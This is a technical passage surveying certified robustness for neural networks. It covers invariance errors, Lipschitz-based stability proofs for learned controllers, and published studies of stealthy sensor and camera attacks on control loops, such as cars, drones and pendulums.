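A classifier makes an invariance error when a perturbation changes what an image shows but not the label the classifier gives it. Tramèr and colleagues tested for such errors on MNIST with a classifier certified for 87% of test images at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.4. They changed digits within that limit and asked 40 people to label the results, mixed with unmodified digits. They counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

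An automated method succeeded on 37 of 100 images. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand and succeeded on 88% of them. The people all agreed on 98 of 100 unmodified images of digits.

The certified network kept the original label for 96 of the 100 automatically altered images, including many that people now read as a different digit. It agreed with people on only 63% of the 100 images (the paper's introduction gives 60%) and on 12% of the images altered by hand. Its certificates were valid, but they didn't give it 87% accuracy as judged by people reading the digits.

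Networks trained to resist perturbations made more invariance errors than an ordinary network. On the automatically altered images at a distance of 0.4 that people had relabelled, the ordinary network's labels matched the human labels 51% of the time, while those of five robust networks matched between 8% and 27% of the time. Most of the five had never been claimed to be robust at that distance. In a separate test, training against larger ℓ∞ perturbations led to more invariance errors. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training images reduced these errors, but networks trained against large perturbations still made more of them than the ordinary network.

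A Lipschitz-based detector can't catch this kind of attack by rejecting inputs with small margins. The network has learned a boundary in the wrong place, so the altered image may lie far from it.

Such errors are probably rare at the budgets that Lipschitz-bounded networks now reach on colour photographs, because the classes of CIFAR-10 are far apart. That separation doesn't rule them out, since an artificial image that people would label differently may be closer than the nearest real image of another class. Some designers have aimed for robustness to ℓ∞ changes of 32/255, and Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10.

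### Judging a guarantee by its budget

Defenders of certificates can reply that a guarantee should be judged within its stated budget. Work on adaptive attacks uses the same standard, requiring the attacker to respect the threat model. The detector that fell from 71.4% to 0% failed by that standard, because the attack stayed within the limit the detector's designers had chosen. Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge that their large perturbations did not refute any certificate.

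The reply is right about the proofs, but relying on a certified detector in a car also requires assuming that attackers stay within ε and that changes within ε don't alter what the sign means. The invariance study shows that the second assumption can fail inside the stated budget. Neither assumption follows from a Lipschitz bound, so an engineer has to justify both from knowledge of the camera, the signs and the likely attackers.

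Another response is to replace the norm with a distance that fits the expected changes. Brau and colleagues point out that the argument behind Lipschitz certificates doesn't depend on pixel norms. They describe work by Abad Rocamora and colleagues (2025) that applies it to text, measuring a perturbation by the number of edits. For images, an engineer could bound how fast the margin falls as a sign rotates. If it falls by at most 0.5 per degree, a margin of 3 protects the label against any rotation of less than 6 degrees. That guarantee would cover only rotation, so an attacker could still use a sticker. For patches, Tramèr lists separate certified defences by Chiang and colleagues (2020) and Xiang and colleagues (2021).

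No engineer can expect to find a distance measure that is small for every harmless change to an image and large for every important one. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as classifying every image correctly. If images with the same true label were always closer together than images with different labels, a system could store one correctly labelled example of each class and give every new image the label of the nearest example.

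## Control-loop studies: gradient bounds that guarantee stability

A controller's errors feed back into its own inputs, whereas a classifier's error on one frame need not affect the next. If an attacker shifts the lane-position reading, the controller steers wrongly, and the next reading depends on where the car has gone. A Lipschitz bound of 4 degrees per metre limits the steering error at each moment, but it doesn't show whether successive errors die out or build up, because that also depends on the car.

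Control engineers call the system under control the plant. Suppose a plant has a single state x, its distance from the target, and obeys

dx/dt = −2x + π(x),

where π is the controller and time is in seconds. The controllers π(x) = 3x and π(x) = −3x both have a Lipschitz constant of 3. With π(x) = −3x, the loop obeys dx/dt = −5x and any deviation quickly disappears. With π(x) = 3x, it obeys dx/dt = x, and a deviation of one millimetre grows to more than a metre in seven seconds. A guarantee for the loop therefore has to take the plant into account.

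### Finite L2 gain

Jin and Lavaei (2018), in *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning*, express the guarantee as a limit on how much the loop amplifies disturbances. Let e(t) be a disturbance added to the controller's output and y(t) the plant's measured state. If the loop starts at rest, it has a finite L2 gain when some finite number γ satisfies

∫₀ᵀ |y(t)|² dt ≤ γ² ∫₀ᵀ |e(t)|² dt

for every disturbance and every time T. The integral of a squared signal is its energy, and the L2 gain is the smallest such γ.

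In the one-state loop, the gain is 0.5 with no controller and 1 with π(x) = x. With π(x) = 3x there is no finite gain, because even a brief disturbance causes a deviation that grows without limit.

The L2 gain limits the average size of the deviation over time, but the deviation may briefly rise far above that average. A gain of 1 means that the root-mean-square deviation is never larger than the root-mean-square disturbance.

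### Sensor errors in the one-state loop

An attacker who can alter the sensor reading by δ changes the loop to

dx/dt = −2x + π(x + δ).

Suppose that π(0) = 0, that the controller's slope is never larger than 1 in size, and that δ is never larger than 0.1 in size. The controller's output is then at most |x| + 0.1 in size. The plant pulls the state back at a rate of 2|x|, so

d|x|/dt ≤ −2|x| + |x| + 0.1 = −|x| + 0.1.

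If |x| is above 0.1, it must shrink. Starting from x = 1, the state is within 0.107 of zero after five seconds and approaches the range from −0.1 to 0.1, whatever the attacker does. The limit of 0.1 can't be lowered, because the state settles at exactly 0.1 when π(x) = x and δ is constant at 0.1.

For a controller with a Lipschitz constant L below 2, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.1 × L / (2 − L), which rises steeply as L approaches the plant's rate of 2. At L = 1.9, the limit is 1.9, or 19 times the sensor error.

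If there is no sensor error and the slope can lie anywhere between −10 and 1, the controller's output is always s · x for some s in that range, because π(0) = 0. Then dx/dt = (s − 2)x. Since s − 2 lies between −12 and −1, the state shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t).

A test that uses only the Lipschitz constant can't certify this loop. The constant may be as large as 10, which also allows the controller π(x) = 10x, and the state then grows as e^(8t). Such a test can't certify stability for any constant of 2 or more. Lower and upper limits on the slope also account for the direction of the controller's response, and in this loop steep slopes are harmless as long as they push the state back towards zero.

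Even with a sensor error |δ| of up to 0.1, a controller with slopes between −10 and 1 still brings the state to within 0.1 of the target. This assumes that the controller reacts instantly. If it read the sensor only four times a second and held its output between readings, π(x) = −10x would overshoot the target and multiply the deviation by 1.36 at every reading.

### The IQC stability theorem

Real plants have many states, so engineers need a general test. Megretski and Rantzer's stability theorem supplies one for a loop made of a stable linear plant G and a component Δ, here the neural network. The plant turns its input u into y = G(u), and the component closes the loop with u = Δ(y) + e. Write Ĝ(jω) for the plant's response to a signal of frequency ω, which is 1/(2 + jω) for the one-state plant. As Jin and Lavaei state the theorem, the loop has a finite L2 gain if three conditions hold:

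1. For every τ between 0 and 1, the loop with τΔ in place of Δ is well posed, meaning that each disturbance produces a solution that does not depend on future disturbances.
2. For every such τ, τΔ satisfies the integral quadratic constraint given by Π.
3. For some ε > 0, [Ĝ(jω); I]* Π(jω) [Ĝ(jω); I] ≤ −εI at every frequency.

No nonzero signal can sustain itself around the loop without a disturbance. It would have to pass through both the component and the plant, but the constraint on the component makes a certain integral of the signal non-negative, while the condition on the plant makes the same integral negative. The factor τ lets the proof start with the component disconnected, when the loop is certainly stable, and gradually increase the component's effect to full strength.

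For slopes between −10 and 1, the component's input y and output w satisfy (w + 10y)(y − w) ≥ 0, or 10y² − 9yw − w² ≥ 0. Putting the one-state plant's response into the third condition gives

−8/(4 + ω²) − 1,

which is below −1 at every frequency, so the loop passes. With only a Lipschitz constant of 10, the constraint is 100y² − w² ≥ 0 and the expression becomes 100/(4 + ω²) − 1. At zero frequency this equals 24, so the test fails.

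### From all frequencies to one matrix

A computer can't check infinitely many frequencies one by one. The Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma, a classical result in control theory, replaces them with a single matrix inequality. Suppose the plant obeys dx/dt = Ax + Bu, its output is the state itself, and the component satisfies a quadratic constraint with a constant matrix M. The third condition then holds if there is a symmetric matrix P for which

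[AᵀP + PA, PB; BᵀP, 0] + M ≺ 0,

where ≺ 0 means that all eigenvalues are negative. The entries depend linearly on P, so a semidefinite programming solver can search for it.

For the one-state plant, A = −2 and B = 1, and P is a single number p. With the slope limits −10 and 1, M has rows (10, −4.5) and (−4.5, −1). Choosing p = 4.5 gives

[−18, 4.5; 4.5, 0] + [10, −4.5; −4.5, −1] = [−8, 0; 0, −1],

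so the inequality holds.

The matrix P also gives a direct proof of stability. Let V = 4.5x², a measure of how far the plant is from its target. Without a disturbance, V changes at the rate 9x(−2x + w) = −18x² + 9xw. Adding the non-negative quantity 10x² − 9xw − w² gives −8x² − w², so V must fall whenever x isn't zero. A function that falls in this way along the loop's path is called a Lyapunov function.

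### Limits on each partial derivative

Jin and Lavaei applied this method to policies, which are controllers trained by reinforcement learning. This training repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to increase the reward its actions receive, so a stability proof that depends on particular weights would have to be repeated after every update.

They instead proved stability for every policy whose partial derivatives stay within chosen limits. For action i and sensor reading j, the limits are

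ξ̲ᵢⱼ ≤ ∂πᵢ/∂xⱼ ≤ ξ̄ᵢⱼ.

To turn these limits into a quadratic constraint, change the readings from one state to another one at a time. Let Δxⱼ be the change in reading j and qᵢⱼ the resulting change in action i. The total change in action i is the sum of the qᵢⱼ over all readings. Each qᵢⱼ equals Δxⱼ times a slope within the limits, so

(qᵢⱼ − ξ̲ᵢⱼΔxⱼ)(ξ̄ᵢⱼΔxⱼ − qᵢⱼ) ≥ 0.

This is the slope constraint that LipSDP applies to a single neuron, applied here to one input and one output of the whole policy. Multiplying each inequality by a number λᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and adding the results gives one quadratic constraint whose multipliers the solver can choose.

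Jin and Lavaei illustrate the benefit with a function that has two inputs and two outputs:

f(x₁, x₂) = (tanh(0.5x₁) − ax₁, sin x₂),

where a is unknown but at most 0.1 in size. Its Lipschitz constant is 1. The separate limits show in addition that the first output depends only on x₁, with a slope between −0.1 and 0.6, and that the second depends only on x₂. A Lipschitz constant of 1 would also permit each output to respond to both inputs.

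Zero limits are especially useful when several controllers work together and each sees only some of the readings. An engineer who knows that controller i never receives reading j can set both limits to zero without examining the network.

### The semidefinite test for a policy

The complete test also includes the disturbance e. It looks for a matrix P with no negative eigenvalues, multipliers λᵢⱼ and a gain γ that make the following inequality hold for all signals:

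dV/dt + (the sum of the slope constraints) < γ|e|² − |y|²/γ, where V = xᵀPx.

The sum of the slope constraints is never negative, so it can be dropped. Integrating the remaining terms from 0 to T, with the plant starting at rest, gives the condition that defines an L2 gain of at most γ.

The solver works with a fixed set of limits and a fixed γ, and the engineer raises γ until the solver finds a solution. Repeating this for wider limits shows how steep the policy may become. The size of the matrix depends on the number of states and actions, not on the number of neurons. A plant with 15 states and four actions has at most 60 terms qᵢⱼ, whether the policy has ten neurons or ten million. (Someone still has to prove that the network obeys the limits, and that does depend on its size.)

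The plant must be stable before the learned policy is connected. If it isn't, the engineer first stabilizes it with a conventional controller and lets the policy improve on that controller. The plant may also have a nonlinear part, which the test treats as one more component with its own integral quadratic constraint.

The test can reject a stable loop because it lets the terms qᵢⱼ vary independently, even though one network produces them all. For a linear plant, Jin and Lavaei proved that splitting the policy into these terms is the only source of error. If every combination of terms within the limits keeps the loop stable, the test finds a solution.

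### Training within the limits

The simulations used trust region policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. Jin and Lavaei added penalties for abrupt changes in the action between time steps and for a large policy gradient.

Penalties discourage steep policies but don't rule them out, so the algorithm also enforces a hard limit. Whenever the network's Lipschitz bound l exceeds the certified limit l°, the algorithm multiplies each of the K weight matrices by (l°/l)^(1/K). For example, if a two-layer network has a bound of 4.8 and the limit is 1.2, the algorithm halves both matrices, which reduces the product of the layers' norms to 1.2.

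This rescaling keeps every partial derivative between −l° and l°. It cannot enforce a one-sided limit, such as a limit only on how much an action can fall when a given reading rises.

### Formation flight and a power grid

In one simulation, four aircraft had to keep a set distance from each other, and each received only its distances from its neighbours. In the other, generators in a standard 39-bus model of the New England grid had to bring frequencies back to normal after a disturbance, with limited communication between them. Existing controllers already kept both systems stable. The table gives the largest Lipschitz constant the test could certify for each learned controller.

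| Information used | Formation flight | Power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant only | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Also which readings each controller receives | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Also one-sided limits seen during training | 2.5 | 1.1 |

Knowing which readings each controller receives raised the certified constant by half in both cases, though the paper calls the increase from 0.4 to 0.6 a doubling. The formation-flight controllers stayed within 1.2 throughout training.

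The figures of 2.5 and 1.1 have weaker support. Jin and Lavaei noticed that some partial derivatives were almost always positive, or almost always negative, and narrowed the limits accordingly. The semidefinite test is valid for every policy that obeys the narrower limits, but Jin and Lavaei only observed those limits during training and did not prove them for all readings. Hashemi and colleagues later developed a method that can test a lower and an upper slope together. It could prove the limits for a finished network, one action and one reading at a time.

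In a typical formation-flight task, the learned controllers reduced the cost by 30%, from 58.3 with the existing controller to 41.0. On the grid they reduced it by 53%, from 50.8 to 23.9. Grid controllers trained without the limits at first did slightly better than the limited ones. After about 500 training rounds their performance began to fall, and they eventually destabilised the grid as their Lipschitz constants kept growing.

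These experiments included no attacks, and the certificates hold only over a limited range of plant states. The analysis assumes that each aircraft's angle stays within 90 degrees and that the phase differences in the grid stay within 60 degrees. A finite L2 gain doesn't ensure either condition.

### A limit on the effect of an attack, without an alarm

The L2 gain γ in these proofs applies to disturbances in the controller's output, but it also limits the effect of altered sensor readings. If an attacker adds δ to the readings, the controller outputs π(x + δ) instead of π(x). The difference acts as an output disturbance of at most L · |δ|, where L is the controller's Lipschitz constant, and the loop amplifies it by at most γ. The root-mean-square deviation is therefore at most γ · L times the root-mean-square sensor error, whatever method the attacker uses.

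This limit can be loose. In the one-state loop with slopes between −10 and 1, the gain is 1 and the Lipschitz constant is 10, so a sensor error of 0.1 gives a limit of 1, while the direct calculation gave 0.1. For a controller close to the edge of stability, the limit may be accurate but too large to be useful. With a Lipschitz constant of 1.9, the one-state loop has a finite gain of 10, and a constant sensor error can push the state 19 times as far as the error.

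None of these certificates raises an alarm. In the one-state loop with π(x) = x, a constant sensor error of 0.1 holds the state at 0.1, so the sensor reads 0.2 and the controller outputs 0.2. The same reading and output occur without an attack whenever the state is 0.2. As with any valid Lipschitz bound, altered readings can't violate the slope limits. A residual alarm, which compares each reading with a prediction, uses information that the gradient limits don't contain.

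A steering controller also has no margin between class scores, so the rejection rule for classifiers has no direct equivalent. The engineer can instead compare the certified deviation from the car's path with the space available. If the deviation is at most 10 centimetres and the lane leaves 50, the car can tolerate the attack without detecting it.

### Regions of attraction

When a stability proof holds only near the target, we need to know which starting states it covers. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) computes an ellipsoid of starting states from which the loop is certain to return to its target. The ellipsoid lies inside the region of attraction, which is the full set of such states.

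Their method uses the trained network's weights:

1. Choose a range for the number entering each neuron in the first layer, centred on its value at the target state, and compute the ranges for later neurons as for a local Lipschitz bound.
2. For each neuron, find limits on the slope of a line from the target point on the activation's graph to any other point within the range. For tanh between −1 and 1, the slope lies between 0.76 and 1, compared with 0 and 1 over all inputs.
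3. Solve a semidefinite program for a function V that falls at every time step as long as the ranges hold, and whose ellipsoid V ≤ 1 contains only states for which they do hold.

The argument is local, so the last step ensures that the ranges keep holding as the state moves. If the state is inside the ellipsoid, the ranges hold, so V falls and the state stays inside. Narrower ranges give tighter slope limits but leave less room for the ellipsoid, so Yin and colleagues suggest trying several widths and keeping the one that gives the largest ellipsoid.

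They tested the method on a simulated pendulum 0.5 metres long with a mass of 0.15 kg. A network with two layers of 32 neurons had learned to balance it upright with a torque of at most 0.7 newton-metres. The analysis covered angles of up to 0.73 radians, about 42 degrees, and treated both the torque limit and the pendulum's nonlinearity as components with quadratic constraints. In a second example, they analysed a controller that steers a vehicle whose steering actuator is not known exactly.

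Hashemi and colleagues reached a similar guarantee with a different method. They require V to shrink by at least a fixed factor at every step and write this as a quadratic constraint on the controller network, which their semidefinite program can check. If V shrinks to at most 0.9 of its previous value at each step, it falls by more than half in seven steps.

*Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2025) gives a simpler test for plants whose states and signals are never negative, such as fluid levels in tanks. The test checks the loop only at the controller's weakest and strongest responses. No state may reduce another at the weakest response, and the linear loop must be stable at the strongest. The one-state loop with slopes between −10 and 1 passes because it has no other state to reduce and a slope of 1 gives dx/dt = −x, which is stable.

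If sensor readings become accurate again after a temporary attack while the state is still inside an ellipsoid within the region of attraction, the loop recovers by itself. A monitor could switch to a fallback when the state approaches the edge of the ellipsoid. But the monitor needs the true state, and the attacker may be altering the sensors that measure it. A gust of wind could also push the state to the edge, so the monitor would detect danger without identifying an attack as the cause.

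### Controllers with built-in guarantees

Testing a network only after training is inconvenient if it fails. In *Neural network training under semidefinite constraints*, Pauli, Funcke and colleagues (2022) built the test into training by adding a penalty that grows without limit as the network gets closer to violating the matrix inequality. After each update, the algorithm checks that the inequality still holds. They demonstrated the method with Lipschitz bounds and noted that stability conditions can take the same form.

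Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, removed the need for a constraint. Their networks have a memory, so the output can depend on earlier readings. At each time step, the network combines its memory xₜ and its input uₜ to compute a list of neuron outputs wₜ:

wₜ = σ(D₁₁wₜ + C₁xₜ + D₁₂uₜ + b),

where σ is the activation function. Linear equations then give the output and the next memory from wₜ, xₜ and uₜ. Since wₜ appears on both sides of its own equation, the network has to solve for it, hence "equilibrium" in the name. If D₁₁ has non-zero entries only below its diagonal, the neurons can be computed one after another, as in an ordinary feedforward network.

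Every network in this family is contracting. If two copies start with different memories and receive the same inputs, the difference between their memories after t steps is at most Kαᵗ times the initial difference, for some fixed K and some α below 1. The effect of a single false reading therefore fades exponentially. The designer can also prescribe a Lipschitz bound over entire sequences of inputs, or another incremental integral quadratic constraint.

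The guarantee comes from a direct parameterisation. Training adjusts unrestricted numbers, and a fixed formula converts them into weights that satisfy the constraint, as in some orthogonal layers. Ordinary gradient descent is then enough, and no update can break the guarantee. The survey *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) contrasts this with a convex parameterisation, in which the weights, stability certificate and multipliers must stay inside a convex set during training.

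A contracting controller can still destabilise the loop. For example, π(x) = 3x is contracting because it has no memory, but it destabilises the one-state plant. Revay and colleagues use the Youla–Kucera parameterisation, which describes every controller that stabilises a given linear plant in terms of one freely chosen stable system. If the plant is already stable, the controller runs a model of it and feeds the difference between the reading and the model's prediction into the free system. When the model is exact, the controller's own actions cancel out of that difference, so errors can't circulate. Using a recurrent equilibrium network as the free system restricts training to stabilising controllers, but the guarantee depends on the plant model.

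### Lipschitz-bounded policies under attack

Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, tested policies against attackers who alter the readings the policies receive. The best policies used Sandwich layers, a direct parameterisation derived from the constraints behind LipSDP. Each policy had a certified Lipschitz bound, but the paper does not prove stability for the whole control loop.

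The first task was to swing a simulated pendulum upright and hold it there. A policy with a Lipschitz bound of 4 scored −157, close to the −153 of an unrestricted network. The attacker then changed the readings by up to 0.11 in the ℓ2 norm, using gradients through the entire simulation to choose the most harmful sequence of changes. The unrestricted policy could no longer hold the pendulum upright. The bounded policy still did, with small oscillations, even though the attack could change its torque by up to 4 × 0.11 = 0.44 newton-metres, nearly half the maximum of 1. It also worked with a 0.1-second delay, which made the unrestricted policy fail. Lowering the bound to 3 worsened performance, because swinging the pendulum up requires sharp changes in torque.

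The second task was the video game Pong, with screen images as input and a best possible score of 21. The table shows the smallest attacks that made each policy lose on average. The "steepest slope found" is a local estimate, so the true Lipschitz constant lies between it and the certified bound.

| Policy | Certified bound | Steepest slope found | Score without attack | Smallest winning ℓ2 attack | Smallest winning ℓ∞ attack |
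|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | None | 738 | 20.1 | 19.5 | 0.38 |
| Spectral normalisation | 10 | 2.78 | −19.4 | Loses anyway | Loses anyway |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.3 | 0.49 |
| Orthogonal (Cayley) | 10 | 8.99 | 17.8 | 154 | 1.59 |
| Sandwich | 5 | 4.16 | 17.5 | 183 | 2.01 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 6.90 | 19.5 | Over 200 | 2.08 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 43.3 | 0.63 |

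With a bound of 10, the Sandwich policy withstood ℓ2 attacks ten times as large as the unrestricted policy did, and it scored only slightly lower without an attack. Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm, so its certified bound is the product of the layers' bounds. When that bound was 10, the steepest slope found in the spectrally normalised policies was 2.78, and they never learned to win the game. Barbara and colleagues suggest that such a loose bound restricts training to very smooth policies, which play poorly.

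A tighter bound did not guarantee robustness either. At a Lipschitz bound of 10, the steepest slope found in the orthogonal policy was closer to the certified bound than the one found in the Sandwich policy, but the orthogonal policy was less robust. Barbara and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of functions that Sandwich layers can represent.

The attack sizes are experimental results, and the Pong attack used a weaker method than the pendulum attack. The researchers couldn't compute gradients through the game, so the attack changed the policy's output as much as possible in each frame without planning ahead. An attacker who planned ahead might win with smaller changes.

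Unlike the pendulum controller, the Pong policy chooses from a short list of moves, so it has a margin. An engineer could apply the certified-radius rule to every frame and reject those in which an attack within the budget could have changed the move. Barbara and colleagues did not test such a detector. It would need a fallback that can keep playing. It would also reject clean frames in which two moves are almost equally good, although choosing the wrong one might do no harm.

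## Studies of attacks on cameras and other sensors in control loops

Many perception networks output a number, such as the car's distance from the centre of its lane, so, like the steering controller, they have no classification margin for a detector to test.

If a network estimates a car's position from a camera image, and an attacker can change the image by at most ε in ℓ2 norm, a certified Lipschitz bound L limits the resulting shift in the estimate to L · ε. For example, if L is 2 metres per unit of ℓ2 change and ε is 0.14, the attacker can move the estimate by at most 0.28 metres. If the network's error on unaltered images never exceeds 0.1 metres, the car is within 0.38 metres of the estimated position. A bound of 200 would only limit the shift to 28 metres, which is more than the width of most roads.

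The estimate alone can't reveal an attack, just as the steering controller's readings couldn't. Detection requires other information, such as a second sensor, or earlier frames combined with a model of how the car moves. For example, at 30 frames a second, a sideways jump of 0.5 metres between two consecutive frames implies that the car is sliding at 15 metres per second, which is implausible enough for the detector to flag the estimate.

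### The residual test

Control engineers usually make this comparison with a residual, the difference between a sensor reading and the reading that a model predicts. At every time step, the detector works as follows:

1. Take the previous estimate of the car's state and the last steering command, and use the motion model to predict the next reading.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual reading to get the residual.
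3. Raise an alarm if the residual is too large. The common chi-squared detector squares the residual, divides it by its normal variance and compares the result with a threshold.
4. If there is no alarm, correct the predicted state by a fraction of the residual and use the result in the next step.

*Filtering Approaches for Dealing with Noise in Anomaly Detection* (2019) describes the Kalman filter as the standard estimator for this test. The filter uses the known noise levels to choose the fraction in step 4. Without an attack, its residual follows a normal distribution around zero, so the engineer can calculate the false positive rate for any threshold.

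Suppose the residual has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. A threshold of 0.196 metres gives a false positive rate of 5%, or three false alarms every two seconds at 30 frames a second. To get only one false alarm an hour, the engineer has to raise the threshold to about 0.44 metres, which lets larger attacks through. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) detector adds up the amounts by which successive residuals exceed their usual size, so it can catch a long run of slightly large residuals that would each fall below the threshold.

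### Adding a certified bound

The residual test doesn't use L, but an engineer could use a certified bound to calculate the most that an attack within the budget can add to a residual. Suppose the prediction comes from wheel sensors that the attacker can't reach and is never wrong by more than 0.05 metres. If the network's error is at most 0.1 metres, the residual without an attack can't exceed 0.15 metres. An attack within the budget adds at most 0.28 metres, for a total of 0.43.

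- A residual of up to 0.15 metres raises no alarm. The image may still be altered, but the reading is then wrong by at most 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20 metres.
- A residual between 0.15 and 0.43 shows that something is wrong, and an attack within the budget could be the cause.
- A residual above 0.43 means that the attacker has exceeded the budget, a sensor has failed, or one of the assumed limits is false.

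The alarm threshold of 0.15 depends on the wheel sensors and the limits on normal errors, not on L. Raising it to 0.43 to make use of L would mean that no attack within the budget could set off the alarm. L does add a second limit on the harm an attack can do. With L = 0.5, for example, the reading could be wrong by at most 0.17 metres, which is tighter than the 0.20 metres that the residual test ensures.

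Errors below the threshold can accumulate when the prediction depends on earlier readings from the same camera. Suppose the estimator corrects its prediction by a fifth of the residual, and the attacker keeps the residual at 0.15 metres. The estimate then drifts by 0.03 metres per frame, or 0.9 metres in a second at 30 frames per second. The alarm does not sound because the prediction drifts with the false readings.

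A certified bound prevents this particular drift. An attacker who stays within the budget can't move a reading more than 0.28 metres from its clean value, and because this estimator only averages readings with predictions, the attack can't shift the estimate by more than 0.28 metres either. The bound no longer limits the position error in this way if the network estimates speed and the car adds up the speeds to find its position. A constant speed error of 0.1 metres per second, even within a certified bound, becomes a position error of 6 metres after a minute.

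### Attacks that imitate a healthy control loop

*Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022) examines what an attacker could do with no limit on the size of the changes. It defines an attack as stealthy if no detector's true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate by more than a chosen small amount at any time after the attack begins.

A plant with a single state x shows how such an attack works. Suppose that at each step

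xₜ₊₁ = 1.1xₜ + uₜ + noise,

so the deviation x grows by 10% per step if the controller does nothing. The controller sets u to −0.6 times the position it gets from the camera, and the deviation then halves at each step. The attacker replaces each image with one taken from a false position, x − s, and increases the displacement s by 10% per step.

The false position e = x − s then obeys eₜ₊₁ = 0.5eₜ + noise, exactly as the real position would without an attack, so the camera appears to show the car returning normally to its target. The car's actual position is e + s, and if s starts at one millimetre, it passes one metre after 73 steps.

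The attack's only trace in the readings is the initial jump of one millimetre. If the plant's own noise has a standard deviation of one centimetre, no detector can have a true positive rate more than 4 percentage points above its false positive rate, however long it runs.

This attack works only if the plant is unstable without its controller. If the factor were 0.9 instead of 1.1, a tenth of the displacement would fade at every step, and the attacker would have to replace it. Each replacement adds to the residual, so if the attacker can hide only one centimetre per step, the displacement can't grow beyond 10 centimetres. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) restricts its analysis to systems that are stable without a controller, in which the estimation error stays bounded under any attack that its residual detector misses.

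Khazraei and colleagues prove that an attacker can cause arbitrarily large deviations in a linear plant with linear feedback if the plant is unstable, although the attack is hard to detect only if the perception network's normal error is small. For nonlinear plants and controllers, the proof also requires limits on how quickly their slopes change. A controller that returns the plant to its target faster makes these conditions easier to meet, and so helps the attacker hide, because the trace of the initial jump fades sooner. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a system that fails them may still be vulnerable.

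### What the attacker must know and control

The attacker needs a model of the plant and the ability to replace the camera images, but not the weights of the perception network or the statistics of the noise. If the detector also uses other sensors, the attacker must falsify their readings to match the images. Khazraei and colleagues point to attacks on production cars in which researchers installed modified firmware, and to the interception of messages between the camera and the controller.

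For a nonlinear plant, an attacker who replaces sensor measurements is harder to detect if they can also estimate the true state, for example by reading the genuine measurements first. Without such an estimate, the attacker must trade off staying hidden against causing a large deviation. For a linear plant, the deviation follows the same equation with or without an estimate.

Khazraei and colleagues simulated a car travelling at 25 metres per second that keeps its lane using a camera and a heading sensor. With an initial displacement of one millimetre and an initial heading error of 0.001 radians, the displacement grows by 2.5 centimetres per second in their linear model of the car. The sign of the initial displacement determined whether the car drifted left or right. Over 1,000 runs, chi-squared and CUSUM detectors with a false positive rate of 5% raised alarms about as often during the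 attack as before it.

They also attacked a simulated pendulum whose controller used images of the rod. The attack drove the rod into the unsafe region both with and without an estimate of the true state. The residuals looked normal when the attack used no estimate, and when it used one whose error was at most 0.05.

These simulations support the idea behind the attack better than they support the exact theorems. For the pendulum, one condition requires a sum below 0.057, but the paper's constants make the first term alone at least 0.066. For the car, the relevant product should be below 0.032. The paper reports 0.0106, but its constants give about 0.032. The attacks could still succeed, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

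A certified Lipschitz bound doesn't prevent this attack, because the false image is a realistic view from the wrong position and can differ from the true image by any amount. If the attacker had to stay within a budget of 0.14, the earlier bound of 2 would limit the camera's displacement to 0.28 metres. Readings from other sensors would need their own limits.

In *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Khazraei, Meng and Pajic (2023) studied drones that follow or land on a moving vehicle by looking for a square marker on it. If an attacker moves only the marker in the camera image, the drone changes course, and a detector can notice the change in the satellite positioning and motion sensor readings. To avoid this, their attack redraws the marker at a false position and size and also shifts the other sensor readings by the amount the drone's equations of motion require.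 In a robotics simulator, the attack made the drone leave its intended path or land in the wrong place without alerting either a chi-squared detector or one based on deep learning.

Even a better detector can't distinguish between situations that produce the same readings. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a study of learned control in mobile phone networks, constructs two trajectories with identical measurements. It argues that a miss rate measured under random sensor errors can't be used to estimate how often a detector would miss an attacker who can produce such measurements. *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) describes a monitor for industrial plants that checks whether an attacker who stays below the alarm threshold could bring the plant to an unsafe state before being detected. The monitor can therefore warn of danger without first establishing that an attack is under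 way.

### Control with a bounded perception error

If the detector may miss an attack, the controller has to tolerate the resulting error. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) designs controllers that use a learned perception system to estimate the position of a known linear plant. Perception tends to get worse away from the training data, so when an error moves the plant to an unfamiliar position, the next error may be larger.

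Their analysis limits both halves of the circle. Let d be the car's distance from the nearest training position and R₀ the largest perception error at the training positions. If the error grows by at most S metres per metre of distance, then

error ≤ R₀ + S · d.

Let D be the largest distance the car would reach with perfect perception, and Φ the most by which the control loop can amplify a perception error. Then

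d ≤ D + Φ · error.

Substituting the second inequality into the first gives

error ≤ (R₀ + S · D) / (1 − S · Φ),

provided that S · Φ is below 1 and the car stays in the region where S is valid. (The paper's own formula omits the S in front of D, which makes the limit too low if S is above 1.)

Suppose R₀ is 0.05 metres, S is 0.2, D is 0.3 metres and Φ is 2. The perception error is then at most 0.18 metres, and the car stays within 0.67 metres of a training position. If Φ were 5, S · Φ would equal 1 and there would be no guarantee. Dean and colleagues add the condition on Φ to the design of the controller, which makes it less sensitive to perception errors but may make it follow its route less closely. They also prove that for some systems any weaker condition allows a perception error that destabilises the loop.

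The slope S describes how the error changes as the car moves, so it doesn't cover an attacker who alters the pixels while the car stays still. A certified Lipschitz bound for the network could cover this attack by adding L · ε to R₀, but the bound needs to be tight if the loop amplifies errors. With the earlier figure of 0.28 metres, the limit on the perception error rises from 0.18 to 0.65 metres, and the car could end up 1.6 metres from the training data.

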